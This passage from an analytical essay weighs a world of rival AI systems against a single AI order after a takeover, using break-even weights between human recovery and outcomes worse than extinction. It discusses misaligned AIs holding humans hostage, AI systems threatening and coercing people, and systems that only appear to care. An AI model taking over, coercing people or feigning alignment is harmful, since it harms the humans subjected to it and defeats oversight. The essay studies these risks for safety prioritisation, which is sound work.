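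Another group used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss), with −1 and +1 for very mild states. The table gives the average percentage of happy people they required.

| | Extreme suffering | Mild suffering |
|---|---|---|
| **Extreme happiness** | 72% | 62% |
| **Mild happiness** | 82% | 65% |

These answers are hard to use as moral weights. If "mild" means 1 and "extreme" means 100, a classical utilitarian would require about 99 per cent of people to be mildly happy to balance extreme suffering in the rest, but only about 1 per cent to be extremely happy to balance mild suffering. Participants gave 82 and 62 per cent. They seem to have wanted a comfortable majority of happy people regardless of how intense the happiness and suffering were.

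Averages also hide large differences. If half of a group required 51 per cent happy people and the other half required 99 per cent, the average would be 75 per cent, or 3 to 1, even though the second half required 99 to 1. The real answers were less divided than in this example.

Caviola and colleagues then told people that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense. The average fell to about 61 per cent, the most common answer was 51, and 37 per cent of participants chose 50 or 51. So part of the extra weight given to suffering in the other studies probably reflects a belief that the pain of torture is more intense than the pleasure of love. But some extra weight remained, which suggests that many people also give suffering more moral importance than equally intense happiness.

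The imbalance disappeared when participants were asked about adding one person to a world of a million neutral lives. They thought an extremely happy person would improve that world about as much as an extremely unhappy one would worsen it. This result is evidence against the asymmetry being a common belief, and so is an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears. Nearly 75 per cent of his respondents said that both a possible child's happiness and its suffering would be morally relevant to a couple's decision about whether to have the child, and only 15 per cent said that suffering alone would be.

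People gave more extreme answers in a much smaller study. Rozin and Royzman asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All refused, and all but one said that no number of beneficiaries would change their minds. They would have been causing the pain themselves, so they may have been following a rule against hurting someone rather than judging which world is better.

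Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites the survey results of Caviola and colleagues as support for the center's own priorities. The survey alone is not enough to support them, because a ratio of 3 to 1, or even 10 to 1, is far below Gloor's rough threshold of 100. The priority would have to come mostly from a belief that miserable futures are large and probable.

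### The case that the future is good on balance

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, expect a future shaped by humans or their descendants to be good on most views that judge outcomes by welfare. Future agents might want what we would want after careful reflection, or their preferences might be unrelated to ours, but they are very unlikely to value exactly what we think bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect more resources to go into deliberately creating happiness than misery. The main danger is suffering as a side effect, which even slight concern for its victims could greatly reduce.

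They acknowledge that the result depends on one's moral view. The future looks bad on views that focus relatively strongly on suffering. They also simply projected today's world, including its animals, into space. Their model gave a positive total when they weighted each animal by its number of neurons and a negative total when they used the square root of that number.

Their argument supports placing a high value on human recovery, but it is less informative about the rest of a world with rival AIs. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the badness in possible futures to come from indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI systems. And even if few agents would value misery, threats can lead to torment that no agent wants for its own sake.

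A common reply to moral doubt is to keep humanity alive and let wiser descendants decide. Brauner and Grosse-Holz find only modest value in this approach. In a model where the future's value probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option to decide later adds 0.07. Descendants can use the option only if they are in control and mean well, and those futures are already comparatively safe. Humans who recover among rival AI systems can still reconsider what to do next, but the option doesn't help people whom an AI system is holding in torment.

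### An Earth-sized disaster and a cosmic good

The weight also depends heavily on the size of the good future. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people, which assumes humanity spreads far beyond Earth. If each of them lives 80 good years, the good future is worth 8 × 10²⁹ units. The thousand years of torment for ten million people at a time still come to 2 × 10¹¹ units, so the classical weight falls from 0.2 to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹, and it would still be negligible if suffering counted a thousand times more.

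Now suppose the bad outcome is just as large, with 10²⁸ people each living 80 years in torment. At the same intensity of 20, the weight is 20 even for a classical utilitarian, and 200 for someone who counts suffering ten times as much.

| | Good future on Earth | Cosmic good future |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten million people in torment at a time** | 0.2 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| **Cosmic torment** | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 20 |

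Someone who assumes that recovered humans could fill the galaxy should consider whether rival AI systems could fill it too, perhaps with digital minds that they threaten. If digital minds can feel happiness, they can presumably also feel pain. It would be inconsistent to allow space travel and digital minds in the good future but not in the bad one.

There can still be good reasons to treat extreme suffering and a good future differently. A misaligned system might need only ten million hostages and use the rest of the galaxy for something that feels nothing. Or humans might recover only a share of Earth while AI systems keep everything beyond it, which would make a good future on a cosmic scale impossible.

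Some moral views also imply that a cosmic-scale good does not automatically outweigh an Earth-sized disaster. According to the asymmetry in population ethics, the happiness of trillions of people not yet born adds no value. Gloor mentions that the value of a whole history may have an upper limit, so that beyond some point more happy people make little difference.

### Being unsure which view is right

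A reader who cannot choose between these views might give each one a probability and take the average. The view with the largest weight then tends to determine the average. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that the weight is 0.2, and gives a 1 per cent chance to a weight of a million, gets an average of about 10,000. If the unlikely view makes the weight infinite, the average is infinite however small that view's probability.

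Part of the trouble comes from the choice of unit. Take two equally probable views, one with a weight of 0.1 and the other with a weight of 10. The average weight is

½ × 0.1 + ½ × 10 = 5.05,

so the bad outcome seems about five times as important as the good one. But we could measure the good future in units of the bad outcome. It is then worth 10 on one view and 0.1 on the other, which also averages 5.05, and now the good future seems five times as important. Nothing about the views has changed. An average makes sense only after we decide how a unit on one view compares with a unit on another, and the views themselves don't tell us that.

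Gloor points to two alternatives. In a moral parliament, we imagine giving each view delegates in proportion to how probable we think it is, and the delegates bargain over what to do. In variance voting, which the philosopher William MacAskill has proposed, we rescale each view's scores to have the same spread across the available options, so that no view wins just because its numbers are bigger.

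With only two options, variance voting reduces to a majority vote. If someone gives 60 per cent credence to a view on which rivals are better and 40 per cent to one on which a single order is better, the method picks rivals, however bad they are on the second view. Adding a third option can change the result, for example safeguards that make recovery slightly less likely but remove most of the danger from threats.

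| Option | Classical view (60%) | Suffering-focused view (40%) | Combined score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals without safeguards | 10 | −100 | −0.08 |
| Rivals with safeguards | 9 | −5 | 0.62 |
| Single AI order | 0 | 0 | −0.54 |

Rival AI systems with safeguards get the highest combined score by a wide margin, although neither view ranks them first. The safeguards lose little value on the classical view and prevent nearly all of the harm that matters on the suffering-focused view. But the scores depend on which options are listed, and rescaling them can give a view on which little is at stake as much weight as one on which a catastrophe is at stake.

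## When the worst cases outweigh the chance of recovery

Once someone has chosen a weight for the bad outcome, the choice between rival AI systems and a single AI order depends on how likely each world is to end well or badly. Count extinction as 0, the recovery of human control as +1, and an outcome worse than extinction as −*L*, where *L* is the weight. Let *a* be the chance that a world ends in recovery, and *b* the chance that it ends in the bad outcome. If every other ending counts as 0, the world is worth, on average,

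*a* − *L* × *b*.

Rivals are therefore the better choice when

gain in *a* > *L* × gain in *b*,

where each gain is the figure for the rivals minus the figure for the single order. If rivals make both endings more likely, dividing the gain in *a* by the gain in *b* gives the break-even weight. Someone whose own weight is lower than this should prefer rivals, and someone whose weight is higher should prefer the single order.

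If rivals offer a greater chance of recovery and do not increase *b*, they are better no matter how much weight the bad outcome gets, because the single order is at least as likely to produce it.

The weight also makes no difference if rivals add to *b* and offer no more chance of recovery. This could happen if the single system might be friendly, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, where it has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a friendly ruler counts as +1, a world of rivals with a higher *b* and a 5 per cent chance of recovery is worse at every weight.

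Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects Maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It argues that many other ways of improving the long-term future may have as much expected value as preventing existential catastrophe. Maxipok counts both extinction and endless torment as failures, so anyone who follows it will choose the world with the higher *a*, regardless of *b*.

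### An invented case

Nobody knows *a* or *b* for either world. The figures below and their later variations are illustrative and not based on evidence.

| | Recovery (*a*) | Worse than extinction (*b*) | Value if *L* = 1 | Value if *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single AI order | 1% | 0.5% | 0.005 | −0.04 |
| Rivals | 5% | 1.5% | 0.035 | −0.10 |
| Rivals with safeguards | 5% | 0.7% | 0.043 | −0.02 |

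The single order has a small chance of recovery because the ruling system might eventually break down. Compared with the single order, rivals without safeguards add 4 percentage points to the chance of recovery and 1 point to the chance of the bad outcome, so the break-even weight on the bad outcome, relative to recovery, is 4. At a weight of 1 rivals are better, and at a weight of 10 the single order is less bad.

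In the earlier example, where the disaster and the recovery were both confined to Earth, the weight was 0.2 for a classical utilitarian and 2 for someone who counts suffering ten times as much. Both should choose rivals here. The asymmetry gave a weight of 4, so someone who accepts the asymmetry would be indifferent. Someone who thinks nothing can outweigh the worst suffering should choose the single order, because it has the lower *b*.

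At a weight of 10, both worlds are worse than extinction on average. The single order falls below zero at a weight of 2, and rivals at about 3.3. At a weight of 3.5, the single order is worth −0.0075 and rivals −0.0025, so rivals are still less bad.

A negative average is not a reason to hasten extinction. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor advises people whose main concern is preventing suffering not to increase extinction risks, and to look for ways to reduce future harm that other people can support. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* also suggests that it might be better to reduce the dangers humanity will face than to prevent it from having a future. Safeguards are one way to reduce those dangers.

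If safeguards such as surrogate goals cut the rivals' *b* from 1.5 to 0.7 per cent, the break-even weight rises from 4 to 20. Rivals are then better than the single order even at a weight of 10.

Safeguards may also make recovery less likely, and the acceptable loss depends on the weight. At a weight of 10, cutting *b* by 0.8 points offsets an 8-point fall in the chance of recovery. The safeguards would therefore improve the world of rivals even if they removed its 5 per cent chance of recovery, though the single order would then be better still. At a weight of 1, the same cut offsets a fall of 0.8 points, so safeguards that lowered the chance of recovery from 5 to 4 per cent would do slightly more harm than good.

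The comparison also changes if people might survive without power. In Thompson's economic model, a patient AI ruler has a reason to leave people some of what they produce. Suppose the single order has a 10 per cent chance of leaving people with powerless but decent lives, worth a fifth as much as recovery. That adds 0.02 to its value and halves the break-even weight from 4 to 2. Rivals might also leave people in this position, and then only the difference between the two worlds would count.

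### Why variance does not settle the choice

In the invented case, rivals have about four times the variance of the single order at a weight of 1 and about three times at a weight of 10, but they are the better choice only at the lower weight.

Two worlds can have the same variance even if one is good on average and the other is bad. If the rivals' two probabilities were swapped, giving a 1.5 per cent chance of recovery and a 5 per cent chance of the bad outcome, the variance at a weight of 1 would be the same, but the average would fall from 0.035 to −0.035.

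Variance can also rise without any new danger. Giving someone more in every possible situation may increase the variance of what they have, but they will still be pleased (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). Similarly, if rivals raised the chance of recovery to 5 per cent and left *b* at 0.5 per cent, they would have more variance than the single order and be better at every weight.

In *Increasing Risk*, the economists Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) compared four definitions of when one gamble is riskier than another. They proved that three are equivalent to one another, but the fourth, based on variance, is not equivalent to them. One of the three is based on the mean-preserving spread, which moves probability from the middle of a distribution toward both ends without changing the average.

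At the break-even weight of 4, going from the single order to rivals is exactly such a spread. It takes 5 points of probability away from the endings worth 0, and gives 4 points to recovery and 1 point to the bad outcome:

4 × 1 − 1 × 4 = 0.

Someone averse to risk would reject rivals at that weight and at slightly lower ones. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, shows that even moderate risk aversion can reverse a ranking based on averages.

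### How small changes in *b* change the answer

The break-even weight depends on the difference between two small probabilities, so it is very sensitive to errors in either. The table changes only the rivals' *b* and keeps the other figures from the invented case.

| Rivals' chance of the bad outcome | Break-even weight |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | None: rivals are better at every weight |
| 0.6% | 40 |
| 0.7% | 20 |
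| 1.0% | 8 |
| 1.5% | 4 |
| 2.5% | 2 |
| 4.5% | 1 |

Raising *b* from 0.6 to 0.7 per cent halves the break-even weight. For someone with a weight of 10, the better choice switches from rivals to the single order at 0.9 per cent. The single order is worth −0.04, while rivals are worth −0.03 if *b* is 0.8 per cent and −0.05 if it is 1.0 per cent. Nobody can estimate the chance of lasting torment among future AI systems to within a tenth of a percentage point.

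In the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide, DiGiovanni acknowledges that the probability of s-risks might depend heavily on factors that people today will remain largely uncertain about. But he argues that people may still be able to influence which long-lasting state the world enters, because they would need to predict the effects of their actions only until the world enters that state. A stable single order would be one such state. He adds that it may be very hard to tell which of these states are more prone to s-risks, which makes *b* hard to estimate.

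An error in estimating *b* matters less if it is the same size in both worlds. Suppose someone discovers a new way for any AI system to cause lasting misery, and it adds half a point to *b* in each world. Both worlds become worse, but the difference in *b* between them is still 1 point, and the break-even weight is still 4. If a discovery doubles *b* in each world instead, the difference grows to 2 points and the break-even weight falls to 2. Evidence that digital minds can suffer might also lower the break-even weight, since it would raise *b* most in whichever world was already more likely to mistreat them.

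Suppose, in an example from Gloor, that 10 per cent of possible futures resemble today's world and another 10 per cent contain suffering on an astronomical scale. Reducing the likelihood of the astronomical futures from 10 to 9 per cent would prevent vastly more suffering than turning every future like today's into a paradise. This depends on the difference in scale, and a one-point reduction in the likelihood of a disaster confined to Earth would prevent far less suffering.

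Choosing the wrong world loses little value when the weight is close to break-even. At a weight of 5, the single order is worth −0.015 and rivals are worth −0.025, a difference of 0.01. Adding the safeguards would raise the value of rivals by 0.04, to 0.015. Someone who uses this weight would do better to work on safeguards for rivals than to argue about which world to prefer.

### When one world's bad outcome is worse

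The single order's worst cases might last longer and affect more people than those among rivals. Each world then needs its own weight, and rivals are better when

gain in *a* > (*L* × *b* for rivals) − (*L* × *b* for the single order).

In the table below, *a* and *b* are the same as in the invented case without safeguards.

| Weight under the single order | Weight among rivals | Value of the single order | Value of rivals | Better choice |
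|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −0.04 | −0.10 | Single order |
| 10 | 5 | −0.04 | −0.025 | Rivals |
| 40 | 10 | −0.19 | −0.10 | Rivals |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | −0.10 | Single order |

Rivals are three times as likely as a single order to produce the bad outcome, but they can still be the better choice if their version is mild enough. If the single order's weight is 10, the rivals' weight has to be below 6. A war that ends after fifty years might meet that condition when compared with a cruel ruler who stays in power for a million years.

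Giving the bad outcome a different weight in each world can also count against rivals. Suppose that both worlds have a 0.5 per cent chance of the bad outcome, with a weight of 2 under the single order and 20 among rivals, where a threatener deliberately makes its victims' lives as bad as it can. The single order is then worth 0 and rivals are worth −0.05. Rivals are worth less because they make the bad outcome worse, even though they don't make it more likely.

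A single weight for each world is itself an average over bad outcomes of very different sizes. Gloor suggests, tentatively, that the severity of suffering risks may follow a power law, in which a few enormous disasters account for most of the total harm. Suppose that the rivals' 1.5 per cent consists of a 1.4 per cent chance of an outcome with a weight of 1 and a 0.1 per cent chance of an outcome with a weight of 100. The expected loss is

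0.014 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.114,

and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the rarer outcome. The average weight is 7.6, although 14 out of 15 bad outcomes have a weight of only 1. Anyone who judged the danger by a typical bad outcome would put the value of rivals at 0.035, when it is really −0.064. Extending the same reasoning to ever smaller chances of ever worse outcomes would let a minute probability decide the whole comparison, which many people take as a reason to distrust averages at that extreme.

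### When recovery and threats have the same cause

So far, *a* and *b* have varied separately. But an AI system that cares about people both improves their chance of recovery and gives other systems a reason to threaten them. Gloor's map of possible futures therefore links extortion to success in giving an AI system human values.

Let *c* be the chance that a powerful AI system that cares about people exists among the rivals. If it does, let *g* be the chance that people recover, and *t* the chance that other systems carry out threats that leave people in a lasting state worse than extinction. Assume for now that neither ending can happen without such a system. Then

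*a* = *c* × *g* and *b* = *c* × *t*,

and the world of rivals is worth

*c* × (*g* − *L* × *t*).

With *c* = 50 per cent, *g* = 10 per cent and *t* = 3 per cent, *a* is 5 per cent and *b* is 1.5 per cent, as in the invented case. If *c* doubles, *a* and *b* both double, so their ratio is still *g*/*t*, or about 3.3.

| Chance of a caring system (*c*) | *a* | *b* | Value if *L* = 1 | Value if *L* = 10 |
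|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.007 | −0.02 |
| 50% | 5% | 1.5% | 0.035 | −0.10 |
| 100% | 10% | 3% | 0.07 | −0.20 |

A caring system therefore makes the world of rivals better for someone whose weight is below 3.3 and worse for someone whose weight is above it. At a weight of 10, rivals are preferable to the single order only if *c* is below 20 per cent, since a world without a caring system mostly ends in ordinary extinction. On these numbers, someone with a high weight should treat a friendly minority among many AI systems as a reason against rivals, unless something protects the friendly systems from threats. People who expect such a minority usually count it in favour of rivals.

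The break-even weight against the single order does change with *c*, because the single order's chances don't depend on *c*. It is 10 when *c* is 20 per cent, 4 when *c* is 50 per cent and 3.6 when *c* is 100 per cent. As *c* rises, the single order's small chances matter less, and the break-even weight approaches *g*/*t*.

Pettigrew makes a similar assumption in a model of human extinction in general. He supposes that a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one, and that preventing extinction raises both probabilities in proportion. The break-even weight is then about 100. His own figures treat the misery as exactly as bad as the happiness is good, a weight of 1, so preventing extinction looks excellent on average. He takes the 100-to-1 ratio from people who expect human welfare to keep improving as it has in the past. Humans were in charge throughout that improvement,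 so it offers little guidance on *g*/*t* in a world where AI systems have taken over.

To improve the ratio, people would have to raise *g* or lower *t*. A working surrogate goal would lower *t*. If *t* falls from 3 to 1.4 per cent, *b* falls to 0.7 per cent, the value in the case with safeguards, and *g*/*t* rises from 3.3 to about 7.1.

The number and strength of the caring systems may affect the ratio too. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write that humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of the AI systems is aligned. One weak caring system might be enough to attract threats but unable to help people recover, so *g* and *t* might both be 4 per cent. Several strong ones might raise *g* to 20 per cent and leave *t* at 4, which would make the ratio 5 instead of 1. A model with a single figure for *c* can't represent this difference.

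Systems that only seem to care about people can make the ratio worse. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a system really cares and a further 10 per cent chance that it only seems to. Its rivals threaten people in both cases, so *b* is still 1.5 per cent, but *a* falls to 4 per cent. The break-even weight against the single order drops from 4 to 3.

Alignment work can make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. Gloor thinks the risk of near misses is probably worth taking for people who care about good futures as much as bad ones, but less clearly so for those who focus on suffering. He still considers alignment work probably positive by the second group's values, especially if researchers take certain precautions, because a system whose goals count suffering as bad would avoid creating much of it as a by-product.

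### When people are the direct targets

AI systems can also pressure people directly if people still own or control something the systems need. Gloor gives the historical example of besieging armies that promised not to torture civilians if the population surrendered.

Let *h* be the extra chance that direct coercion of people ends in a lasting state worse than extinction. The rivals' chance of the bad outcome becomes

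*b* = *c* × *t* + *h*.

If *h* is 0.5 per cent, *b* rises from 1.5 to 2 per cent, and the break-even weight against the single order falls from 4 to about 2.7. The ratio of recovery to the bad outcome now depends on *c*, rising from 1.25 when *c* is 10 per cent to 2.5 at 50 per cent and about 2.9 at 100 per cent. A caring system improves this ratio because the danger from direct coercion exists with or without it. If no system cares about people, *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.5 per cent, so the world of rivals is worse than extinction at any weight.

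But whatever makes people worth coercing may also help them recover. People who still run power stations can bargain with AI systems, form alliances or shut off the electricity. If this adds 1 percentage point to their chance of recovery, *a* becomes 6 per cent and the break-even weight rises again, to about 3.3. *h* may also be small, because direct coercion is unlikely to last once machines can do the work.

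### Comparing the worlds when only ranges are known

Rough ranges are enough for people with very low or very high weights. Suppose that rivals add between 2 and 6 points to the chance of recovery, and between 0.5 and 2 points to the chance of the bad outcome. The break-even weight is lowest when the gain in recovery is small and the added danger is large:

2 ÷ 2 = 1.

It is highest in the opposite case:

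6 ÷ 0.5 = 12.

Wherever the true figures lie within these ranges, someone with a weight below 1 should prefer rivals, and someone with a weight above 12 should prefer the single order. For weights between 1 and 12, the better choice depends on where in the ranges the true figures lie. If the lower end of the range for *b* were zero, no finite weight would guarantee that the single order was better.

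People with weights in between need a best estimate, and they can easily calculate it wrongly. Suppose that rivals certainly add 4 points to the chance of recovery, but are equally likely to add 0.2 or 2 points to the chance of the bad outcome. The break-even weights for the two possibilities are 20 and 2, which average 11. Someone with a weight of 10 might therefore choose rivals. But the average added danger is 1.1 points, and the correct break-even weight is

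4 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 3.6,

so that person should choose the single order. Averaging the break-even weights gives too much influence to the possibility in which rivals are nearly harmless.

Uncertainty about *L* adds a further complication if the same belief affects both *L* and *b*. Suppose there is an even chance that digital minds can suffer. If they can, rivals add 2 points to the chance of a bad outcome with a weight of 20. If they cannot, rivals add nothing, and the weight is 2. On average, rivals add 1 point and the weight is 11, which suggests an expected loss of 0.11. The true expected loss is

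½ × 0.02 × 20 + ½ × 0 × 2 = 0.20.

Multiplying the average likelihood of the bad outcome by its average severity misses almost half of the loss, because the outcome is both more likely and more severe if digital minds can suffer. Calculating the value of each world separately for each belief about whether they can suffer, then averaging the results, avoids this error.
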